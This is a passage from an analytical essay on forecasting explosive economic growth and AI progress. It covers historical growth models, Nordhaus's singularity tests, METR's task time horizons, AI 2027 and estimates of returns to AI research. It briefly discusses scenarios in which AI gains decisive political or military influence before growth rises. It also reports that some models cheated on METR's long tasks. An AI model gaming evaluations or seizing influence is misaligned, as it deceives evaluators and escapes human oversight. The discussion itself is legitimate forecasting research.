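Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested the wrong value of B. Garfinkel had defined the hypothesis as a growth rate proportional to output, B = 1, and rejecting that leaves open every value between 0 and 1, all of which lead to a singularity if the trend continues. Roodman also complained that most of the debate, including Hanson's paper, leaves out what kind of random errors a model allows, and without that any curve can be said to fit. His point about B is fair, but it doesn't answer the example of the single jump, in which data with no continuing trend still produce a positive B. Roodman granted that accelerations may well come in episodes, perhaps all of them in the past, but he denied that this would make ordinary forecasts safe. On Hanson's reading, the next mode would double output in weeks, and the one after might follow within days.

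In *A note on historical economic growth* (Cold Takes, 2021), Holden Karnofsky considers the data a reasonable though ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. The data from before 1500 do seem ambiguous. Whether past growth followed a hyperbola or a series of jumps matters more for the date of another acceleration than for its possibility. A hyperbola gives a specific date because the growth rate depends on the size of the economy, while extrapolating from past jumps gives Hanson's range of dates across two centuries.

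### The break around 1960

Economic growth did not keep accelerating, whatever happened in antiquity. *1960*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, plots the time the world economy took to double against the number of years before 2020. Until about 1960, the points fall in a nearly straight line towards the early twenty-first century. After that, the doubling time stops falling.

A commenter objected that the line depends on the arbitrary choice of 2020, and that counting back from 2050 or 2100 would bunch the last points together and let a straight line pass close to them. Alexander answered that plotting doubling times against output gives a similar picture. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* uses such a graph, which needs no final date and shows growth rates rising roughly in proportion to the size of the economy. The long acceleration is therefore not just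 a result of counting back from 2020, though the graph still depends on DeLong's early figures.

Alexander attributes the break to people having fewer children, which ended the feedback loop that Kremer described. Machines replaced the missing labour, but a tractor can't invent anything. He also argues that the industrial revolution barely appears in his graph because output stayed on its old path, and the only change was that growth began to make people richer instead of more numerous. Roodman's percentiles count against this second claim, because three results in a row above the 90th are hard to reconcile with output staying on trend.

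The obvious inference is that growth is now steady and will stay that way. Defenders of the long view reply that steady growth is the exception in history and needs explaining. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) points out that output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, while world output accelerated over the previous 10,000 years. He believes one theory can explain both the steady growth and the earlier acceleration.

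A simple calculation of Roodman's shows how the theory works. Suppose an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, produces one unit of output, and in each round invests enough to increase each stock by the amount of that output. If technology doesn't change, each round doubles the other inputs and so doubles output, which grows exponentially from 1 to 2, 4 and 8. If the economy can also invest in technology, the first round doubles both the inputs and what each input yields, so output rises to 4. The next round adds 4 to every stock, which triples it, so output rises ninefold to 36, and the multiple keeps increasing with each round.

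The standard growth model, developed by Robert Solow, avoids this by assuming that technology and labour grow at fixed rates whatever the economy does, so constant growth is built into the model as an assumption. Roodman is therefore right that theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth, and this weakens the case for treating growth of 2% or 3% a year as a law of nature.

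The theory also explains why growth has been steady recently. On Davidson's account, growth accelerated only as long as labour, capital and technology all rose with output, and it would accelerate again if something such as AI could make up for the labour that no longer does. The output data don't show when that will happen. Even if Roodman's model is right, the current slow period should push back its predicted date for a singularity. A commenter on the forum thread *Are we approaching the singularity?* notes that periods of slow or fast acceleration tend to persist, which Roodman's equation leaves out, and estimates that allowing for this would add at least 20 to 40 years.

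### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus tested whether the United States was heading for a growth explosion driven by computers by looking for the signs that should precede one, rather than by extending a curve. In his analysis, the outcome depends on how easily computers, software and other "information capital" can replace workers and other inputs. If firms can replace workers easily, they spend a growing share of their money on information capital as it gets cheaper and better, and the economy's growth rate moves towards that of computing. If they can't, labour becomes the bottleneck, and computing takes a shrinking share of costs however fast it improves.

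The elasticity of substitution measures how easily capital can replace labor, and growth can keep accelerating in this kind of model only if it is above 1. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25, a fixed number of workers, and capital that becomes 10% more productive every year. Growth seems to change little for decades, then rises very sharply after about 70 years. Output doubles in less and less time but never becomes infinite on a particular date. Nordhaus defines the singularity as the point when growth passes 20% a year.

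He then derived seven signs to look for, one in what consumers buy and six in how firms produce.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | US data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend a growing share on goods whose prices fall fastest | The share falls slightly | Fails |
| Productivity growth speeds up | Averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, drifting down | Fails |
| Capital takes a growing share of income | Up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Passes |
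| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | 1.5% a year in the 1990s, 0.5% from 2000 to 2012 | Fails |
| Capital grows much faster than output | Slightly slower than output | Fails |
| Information capital is a growing share of all capital | Intellectual property rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Passes |
| Wages grow ever faster | 2.0% a year in the 1990s, 1.1% from 2000 to 2013 | Fails |

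Two of the seven tests pass, and neither suggests that an explosion is close. In the simulation, growth exceeds 20% a year once capital's share of income reaches about 80%. If the share keeps rising at its recent pace, that would happen around 2100, give or take 20 years. The trend in information capital would take more than a century to reach that point.

In *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson noted that four of the paper's six production-side signs have moved in the wrong direction. In the published version, Nordhaus (2021) replaced the tests of wages and capital prices with two others. The first is whether the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1, and the result is ambiguous because the estimates can't be told apart from 1. The second is whether official statistics are missing a boom in productivity. If computers were causing unmeasured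 improvements across the economy, he reasons, productivity would be rising in the industries that use them, and on the whole it isn't. Two of the six tests again pass, though weakly, and Nordhaus still puts the singularity a century or more away.

The published version appeared in 2021, but its data stop in 2014 or 2015, so the tests describe the economy before the AI boom. The long waiting times are also less reliable than the failed tests, because Nordhaus calculates them by extending the rise in capital's share of income in a straight line. In his own model, the rise accelerates as capital accumulates. When capital receives 40% of income and grows 3% a year, the formula makes its share rise by about 0.6 percentage points a year, not much more than the rise he observed. His model would therefore produce a slow rise in capital's share several decades before an explosion, but also if no explosion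 were coming.

### The figures for 2026

Recent US growth is still far below Nordhaus's threshold. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate of 25 November (Axios, November 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). If that rate lasted, output would double in about 16 years, compared with less than four at Nordhaus's threshold. Part of the growth came from business investment in AI infrastructure. Building a data centre adds to output in the year of construction, whether or not its computers later make the economy grow faster.

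Productivity is the better test of whether growth is accelerating, and it doesn't show acceleration either. Growth in output per hour in US businesses outside farming was 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, at the low end of its range for the past two years (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, November 2026).

Capital's share is still rising, as Nordhaus's model predicts. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, December 2026) reports that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the same quarter, which put 2026 on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Counting all the remaining income as capital's share is generous, because it includes depreciation and the earnings of the self-employed. Even on this measure, capital's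 share would take more than 60 years to rise from 50% to 80% at Nordhaus's pace.

### Why output may be a late signal

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, thinks people should take very little comfort from these figures. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), he argues that faster growth would be an effect of more capable AI and would arrive some time after it. He compares extending the output curve to predict AI with extending a graph of global temperature to predict how much fuel people will burn.

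Kokotajlo was responding in part to Christiano, who had proposed measuring takeoff speed by output. By Christiano's definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Kokotajlo cares more about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and gives several reasons it might come before growth picks up. Companies need years to design products, build factories and displace established competitors, while a political or military takeover can be quicker. The first AI systems with a new ability also tend to be very expensive. One that cost a million dollars a day to run could advise a government long before it was cheap enough to replace ordinary workers.

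In one of his scenarios, useful inventions take several years to spread, and AI research accelerates sharply in the meantime. World growth then goes from 3% a year to 300%, with no period of 30% growth in between. In another, a human-level system costs $10,000 per hour of thought, so it gains decisive influence while the economy speeds up only gradually.

Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output was still on its old trend and didn't visibly take off until about 1850. A commenter on the forum copy of the essay objected that growth was already rising by 1700, with world population increasing by 0.18% a year, twice the earlier rate. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries would be a better signal than the world total, but thought most of his argument still held. The example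 is suggestive at best, since Europe's advantage in ships and guns only loosely resembles an advantage in AI.

Simple arithmetic is enough to support the case for a delay, even without the conquest. Suppose an automated sector starts at 0.1% of the economy and doubles every year. In its first year it adds 0.1 percentage points to growth, too little for anyone to notice. In the fourth year it adds 0.8 points, still within the range of a good year, and in the seventh it adds more than 6. Christiano made a similar calculation in a comment on Garfinkel's post, with a sector that doubles every one or two years. Hanson's model follows the same pattern much faster. In his illustration, a new growth mode with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks raises the growth rate in 2041 by a barely visible 6% of its previous value, and within six years the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two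 million years.

Kokotajlo allows that the point of no return could also come when growth accelerates or years later. If machines have to be adopted one industry at a time, growth will speed up noticeably before that point. Ordinary growth in 2026 shows that AI has not yet transformed production as a whole. It is much weaker evidence about what AI can do inside the companies that build it, because their research is a small part of world output.

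## The curve of how long a task AI can complete

Economic figures can lag years behind AI's abilities, so many forecasters prefer a curve that measures ability directly. The one they cite most comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems. It plots each leading model's release date against its time horizon, which is the length of software task the model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model usually needs far less time, and a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that it can work alone for two hours. On METR's graph, the longest horizon rose from 2 seconds in 2019 to about 12 hours in early 2026.

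### Tasks, timings and a fitted curve

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using 170 tasks. The shortest are single decisions that take a few seconds, such as choosing which of four files is a shell script from their names. A person needs about nine minutes to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and about eight hours to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics chips. A computer program scores every answer.

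METR timed most of the longer tasks by paying professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, to do them, with bonuses for finishing faster than others. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which reduces the effect of a few very slow people compared with an ordinary average. METR's researchers estimated the lengths of the 21 tasks that had no usable timings.

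Each model then tries each task about eight times, and METR fits a curve for its chance of success, P:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which P is one half. The exponent β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) reports that METR put the best public models of early 2026 at a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours, which implies a β of about 0.67. The formula then gives such a model an 84% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 15% chance of completing a 167-hour task (a working month).

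Models are more consistent on individual tasks than a 50% horizon might suggest. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes new measurements, GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Seven months, four months or three

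Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days) across 12 leading models from 2019 to early 2025. On a semi-log plot, the points lie close to a straight line. The best model, OpenAI's o3, had a horizon of 110 minutes. Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate.

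o3 was already above the line, and later models stayed above it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and compared the trends on the old and new sets.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days, keeping the old estimates for the earliest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

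Both columns suggest that progress sped up. But the change of tasks alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Figures for single years are even less certain. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Both are much longer than the 89 days that METR later gave for the period since 2024.

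In February 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon it now estimates at about 12 hours, after correcting a fitting error that had inflated recent models' horizons. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that it couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented a new round of tests in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added far longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities were still improving exponentially. The models did less well at work that needs judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical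 arguments.

Forecasts depend heavily on whether the doubling time is seven months or four. A one-hour horizon must double 7.4 times to reach a working month of about 167 hours, which takes 52 months at seven months per doubling and 30 months at four. An error in the current horizon matters much less. Kwa and colleagues considered a horizon of 39 minutes that doubles every 218 days, which would reach one month in 4.8 years. If the true horizon were half as long, that would add only 0.6 years to the forecast, but if the doubling time were twice as long, it would add another 4.8. Criticisms of METR's graph are therefore most serious where they affect the slope.

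### Too few long tasks

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually passes. Understanding AI points out that Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so the 95% confidence interval for its horizon ran from about 5 hours to 66 hours. David Rein of METR stressed that the group meant its warnings about noise literally. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR had human timings for just 5 of those.

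With so few long tasks, the estimate depends more on the choice of curve. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as solved by Opus 4.6. This improved the model's results, but its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its real failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length. Leaving out the public tasks cut the estimate to about 7 hours, mostly because this removed a handful of research-engineering problems on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them.

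Some apparent successes also come from cheating. Metavert reports that when METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours, it judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate. This inflates time horizons at the long end, where data are scarcest.

METR responds that it trusts the trend more than any single point. In January, Thomas Kwa wrote for METR (2026) that he had no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5. But an unusually easy set of tasks raises the estimates for all models together, without changing the slope. And when horizons range from seconds to hours, a twofold error at one end barely changes the slope.

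That is a good defence of the long-run trend, but a weaker one of the recent speed-up, which depends on the noisiest points. A line from GPT-4, at 3.5 minutes in March 2023, to Opus 4.6 in February 2026 gives a doubling time of 4.5 months if Opus 4.6's horizon is 12 hours. The low end of that horizon's margin of error gives 5.3 months, and the high end gives 3.4. Progress since 2023 looks faster than the seven-month trend in every case, but this comparison can't show whether doublings have kept getting shorter.

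### Whose hours

The human timings are uncertain too, and they depend on who does the task. Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors several real problems from METR's own software. One problem that the regular maintainers had fixed in 5 minutes took a contractor 81 minutes. Overall, the contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers because they didn't know the code. AI models succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict, and less often than the maintainers' times would predict. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer.

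If METR calculated the paid professionals' time horizon as it does a model's, they would score only about 1.5 hours, although it paid them for up to eight hours per task. METR considers this figure artificially low because its pay scheme encouraged people to give up early and move on to easier work. A 12-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model beats a person given 12 hours.

Barry estimated that 80% of individual timings are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. In noisy data the most extreme values tend to be exaggerated, so METR probably overestimates the length of its longest tasks. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though Barry couldn't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%. However, METR also leaves out failed human attempts, and ErnestScribbler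 (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting them raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

In the same analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which supports METR's reply. But ErnestScribbler could not test one possible bias. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the slope would also be wrong. Kwa reports a similar worry from a colleague, Tom Cunningham. Most of the long tasks have guessed lengths, so a consistent error in the guesses would distort the apparent acceleration of 2025.

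### Cleaner than real work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and are scored automatically. They require no cooperation with other people, and a single mistake rarely ruins the attempt. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that make real work messier and counted how many each of the longer tasks had. The tasks had 3.2 on average and none had more than 8, whereas writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Among tasks of equal length, each extra feature lowered the models' success rate by about 8 percentage points.

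But the rate of improvement was about the same. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by 40 points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier half and the cleaner half. This is METR's best evidence that its trend applies beyond its own tasks, but it does not cover work with ten or fifteen of these features. The November results on judgment suggest that such work is much harder for models.

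Horizons also vary with the kind of task. Kwa says they are similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. He puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making a cup of coffee in the real world at about two minutes. METR finds that horizons grow exponentially in other fields too, though at very different levels.

Another objection is that a 50% success rate is of little use to someone who wants to hand over the work. In the earlier example, requiring 80% success cuts the horizon from 12 hours to 1.5, and at 99% the formula gives less than a minute. That last figure should not be taken literally. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at nearly the same rate, so it expects stricter horizons to grow at a similar rate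 too. Even if they do, a company that needs near-perfect reliability would wait years longer than the 50% horizon implies.

### Is a tenfold jump always the same size?

METR's formula is based on the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is as big an advance as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), statisticians at Berkeley, tested this assumption in October in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They used METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to fit a flexible curve for how difficulty depends on human time.

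The relationship between task length and difficulty was close to METR's straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes a few minutes, so the first of the two tenfold jumps is much easier than the second. The flexible curve also predicted results better than METR's method did on tasks not used to fit it, with most of the improvement for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For some of these systems, the new horizon fell outside METR's margin of error.

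Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. Their model also scores each system's general ability at the tasks, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores nearly match METR's published horizons, and are closer to them than the new horizons are. So METR's graph may track ability well, with a vertical axis that is slightly mislabelled.

How much the horizon grows as AI improves depends on how quickly difficulty rises with task length. If difficulty is flat over some range of longer tasks, a small improvement in AI will make the horizon grow a lot, and if it rises steeply, the horizon will stall even while AI improves as fast as ever. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the straight-line relationship between task length and difficulty to continue beyond METR's longest tasks, which take about 30 hours. A forecast of when AI will do a month's work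 depends on that relationship continuing.

### From a trend to a date

Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. The timeline model behind it estimated when AI would do the coding in AI research faster and more cheaply than a company's best engineers. It assumed a time horizon that such a system would need, counted the doublings required to get there from the best AI system of early 2025, and added up how long they would take. It gave much of the weight to a version in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

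That corresponds to an exponent of about 1.15 in the growth equation, so the horizon becomes infinite on a finite date. The effect is large even over the 7.4 doublings from an hour to a working month.

| First doubling | One hour to 167 hours, constant doublings | The same, each doubling 10% shorter | Infinite horizon, each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 52 months | 38 months | 70 months |
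| 4 months | 30 months | 22 months | 40 months |
| 3 months | 22 months | 16 months | 30 months |

The date when the horizon becomes infinite depends only on the current doubling time and the 10%. An AI that could complete only one-second tasks today, with the same doubling time, would reach an infinite horizon in the same month.

In June 2025 the physicist and blogger titotal objected in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that several curves fitted the dozen or so data points tolerably well but gave very different dates. The early date, titotal argued, came from AI 2027's assumption about the curve and not from METR's measurements. Kwa and colleagues at METR had already been cautious about choosing a curve. They found that a straight line and a hyperbola fitted poorly, but they declined to fit a curve with a shrinking doubling time because the extra parameters would probably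 fit noise. They also left out a logistic curve, since the horizon showed no sign of levelling off.

The *AI 2027* team accepted some of titotal's technical points but defended shrinking doubling times with an argument that doesn't rely on the fit. Someone who can carry out a one-year project needs few new skills for a two-year one, so later doublings should be easier. And if an AI could do every task that human experts can, however long the task took them, its time horizon would be infinite. METR's paper also makes this second point, and concludes that the trend must eventually become faster than exponential if anyone builds such a system. The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish when the trend will start to bend or how sharply. The trend could stay exponential for another ten doublings first.

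In December 2025 the forecasters replaced the model with one that ties the horizon to computing power and better algorithms instead of directly to time. The new model put full automation of coding a few years later than the first had. The shape of the curve remains the weak point. Kwa says that changing the parameter for how quickly doublings get easier can move the date from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data to set it. The close examination of the first model came from a blogger, which fits a complaint by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) that influential forecasting models lack independent validation. Their report for the research organization RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommends time horizons as one indicator among several.

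Simple extrapolation now gives earlier dates than it did in 2025, when METR's central estimate for a one-month horizon on software tasks was mid-2029. Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026 is 3.8 doublings short of one month. Models would reach one month in early 2028 on the trend since 2019, in mid-2027 on the trend since 2023, and in January 2027 on the trend since 2024. Such forecasts can go out of date quickly, as Cotra (2026) describes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January she predicted a best horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. By early March, with Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, she thought her forecasts for software had been much too conservative.

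Evidence from inside AI companies, however, suggests that horizons are much shorter than forecast. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google released about AI's performance on their own research work. For newer models, he uses horizons that others had extrapolated from a general index of AI benchmarks. At 80% success, these extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. Those in the original *AI 2027* scenario were 111 and 114 times as long, respectively.

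Part of this gap may arise because the companies measure task length by the speed of their own engineers. If so, the difference that METR found between maintainers and contractors could account for a factor of 5 to 18. That difference can't explain Naam's other finding, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than in either projection. Four months is a short period, but this finding concerns the slope of the curve, which METR's defenders regard as the robust part.

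### What an infinite horizon would mean

If the time horizon did become infinite on some date, that singularity would exist only in one way of measuring AI performance. Toby Ord compares the horizon to the mean time between failures, a standard measure in engineering. As a machine's error rate falls to zero, the average time between errors becomes infinite, while the share of correct results only rises to 100%. Likewise, in METR's formula, as the horizon h grows without limit, the chance of success approaches 100% for a task of any length.

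An infinite time horizon would therefore mean perfect reliability on one range of tasks. Ord notes that such a system might still lack creativity, or be unable to learn from few examples or keep learning, because the tasks don't test for these abilities. Another system could solve far harder problems with much less computing power. A finite-time singularity in AI progress would also require each round of self-improvement to take rapidly less time. Ord doubts that growth in the time horizon would cause this, because the time horizon measures the length of tasks, not speed.

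### Why the curve doesn't reveal its cause

In about seven years, AI progressed from completing software tasks that take people seconds to completing ones that take them most of a working day or more. These tasks are self-contained and automatically scored. Changing the tasks, the human timings or the fitted curves changes the estimated pace, but the trend remains. This is stronger evidence about capability than a list of milestones, and the tasks require skills used in AI research.

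But people supplied rapidly growing resources during this period. Between GPT-2 and early 2025, the computing power used to train the leading models rose at least 10,000-fold. As with Moore's law, a straight line on a semi-log plot may depend on inputs that keep growing, and it could bend down if that growth stops.

The steeper slope since 2024 also does not show that AI has begun to speed up its own development. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the slope may have steepened because developers started training models to carry out long sequences of actions, which they say could be a one-time gain. They expected AI to automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours. In 2024 the best models had horizons of well under an hour, so their help with research is unlikely to have caused much of the speed-up that began then.

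Measuring how much AI now helps research requires data on the research itself. Kwa explains that doubling the horizon doesn't double the share of work that AI can take over, because the remaining failures tend to be more complicated and take people longer to fix. Converting a horizon into a research speed-up requires records of how long people spend writing instructions, waiting for results, checking them and doing the rest by hand. METR's graph doesn't include these records. For its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR used data from inside the company.

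## Measuring the returns to AI research

The time-horizon curve shows how much AI has improved at software tasks, but not how much research each improvement took. As with chips, the amount of research needed for each improvement largely determines whether progress would keep speeding up once AI systems did the research themselves.

In 2025 and 2026 a few small groups tried to measure the returns to AI research. They focused on software (algorithms, training methods and data) because a company can run a better program on its existing chips almost at once, while better chips take years to design and make.

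### From research effort to a growth exponent

Let A be the efficiency of AI software. If a company can get the same performance from half the computing power, A has doubled. Let E be research effort, such as the number of researchers at work. Economists relate the two with an ideas production function:

dA/dt = cE^λ A^(1−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra researchers add. With λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and with a lower value they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, and c is a constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

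(dA/dt)/A = cE^λ/A^β

With λ = 1, this is the model that Bloom and colleagues applied to chips.

As long as people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies hire. Once programs do all of it, E depends on A. Doubling the programs' efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many of them, so E is proportional to A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = c′A^(1 + λ − β)

The growth exponent p is therefore 1 + λ − β. Writing r for the ratio λ/β turns this into

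p = 1 + β(r − 1)

The ratio r measures the returns to research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, p is also above 1, and growth accelerates towards a finite-time singularity. If r is below 1, growth is slower than exponential.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a simple example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One program writes one research paper a month, and two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two programs. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the doublings last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and infinitely many would fit into 8 months if the pattern continued. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but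 progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the last and slows down if it takes more. Exactly twice as much corresponds to r = 1.

### Nineteen months, or never

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, put numbers into this equation. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. Averaging estimates from three fields of AI research, they get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling of efficiency takes 0.76 times as long as the one before (2^(−0.39) ≈ 0.76).

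Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace. Each later doubling takes 0.763 times as long as the one before (3.4 months, 2.6, 2.0 and so on), so the whole infinite series adds up to 4.5/(1 − 0.763), or 19 months. They don't expect infinite progress and stop counting at the ninth doubling, after about 17 months. By then progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start.

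The estimate of r is very uncertain, though. For one of the three fields, the 90% interval runs from 0.73 to 2.09. In the table, only r changes, while β stays at 1.01 and the first doubling stays at 4.5 months.

| r | First three doublings, months | Time to a thousandfold gain | All doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 4.5, 5.4, 6.6 | about 10 years | never ends |
| 1 | 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 | just under 4 years | never ends |
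| 1.39 | 4.5, 3.4, 2.6 | 18 months | 19 months |
| 2.09 | 4.5, 2.1, 1.0 | 8 months | 8 months |

At the low end, each doubling takes about 1.2 times as long as the last, so there is no explosion. For language models, the field that matters most here, the interval is 1.07 to 3.21, all of it above 1. But an r of 1.07 puts the final date about eight years away, which leaves a lot of time for something else to change. The interval for the remaining field is wider, at 0.38 to 2.71.

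The timing also depends on λ and β separately. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. That is hard to believe, because researchers compete for the same chips and often have the same ideas. If λ is 1 and r stays at 1.39, β has to be 0.72, and the 19 months become about 26.

The forecast could also be too slow, because Chan and colleagues start from today's pace, while full automation would first bring a huge jump in research effort. They estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate around 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day, and that a day's work by one researcher corresponds to about 500,000. The chips could therefore do the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if a program as good as a top researcher needed no more computing power than today's models. Eth and Davidson guess that the jump might shorten the doubling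 time to a month or two. If the first doubling took one month and r were only 0.7, progress would eventually fizzle, since each doubling would take 35% longer than the last, but efficiency would still grow about thirtyfold in the first year.

The calculation also leaves out the time it takes to train each new system. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) confirms the figure of 19 months but proves that with any fixed delay in the feedback loop, however short, the calculation no longer gives a finite date for the singularity.

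### Where the estimates come from

When progress is steady, r can be calculated from two growth rates. The percentage growth rate of A stays constant only if E^λ grows as fast as A^β, so r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For chips, Bloom and colleagues found that these rates were 35% and 7% a year, respectively, which gives r = 5. Their β of 3.4 for the US economy gives an r of about 0.3.

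The three estimates behind Chan's average come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. They had no direct count of researchers, so they counted published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. For software efficiency, they had only one average growth rate per field instead of a yearly series. Their central estimates of r are between 1.2 and 1.9.

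Eth and Davidson had earlier collected a wider set of estimates, most of them also from Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (90% range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, use of data | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure comes from dividing a typical 28% yearly gain in the efficiency of algorithms by the 7% yearly growth of programming jobs and computer science degrees, and Eth and Davidson advise treating it with great caution. They then raised their estimate for AI to a best guess of 1 to 4, adding perhaps a factor of two for improvements made after a model's main training and another factor of two for new abilities that efficiency figures miss. Raising the estimate for these reasons is reasonable, but the sizes of the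 two adjustments are judged rather than measured, and together they could affect the estimate more than all the data in the table.

Counting papers leaves out ideas from neighbouring fields. Language models rely on "residual connections", for example, which came from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried another measure of research effort, based on OpenAI's staff and computing power. Each year from 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's computing power grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency roughly tripled. If computing gets two-thirds of the weight, as its share of spending suggests, r comes to 0.96. But this measure ignores what OpenAI learned from outsiders. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI, so including it would raise r.

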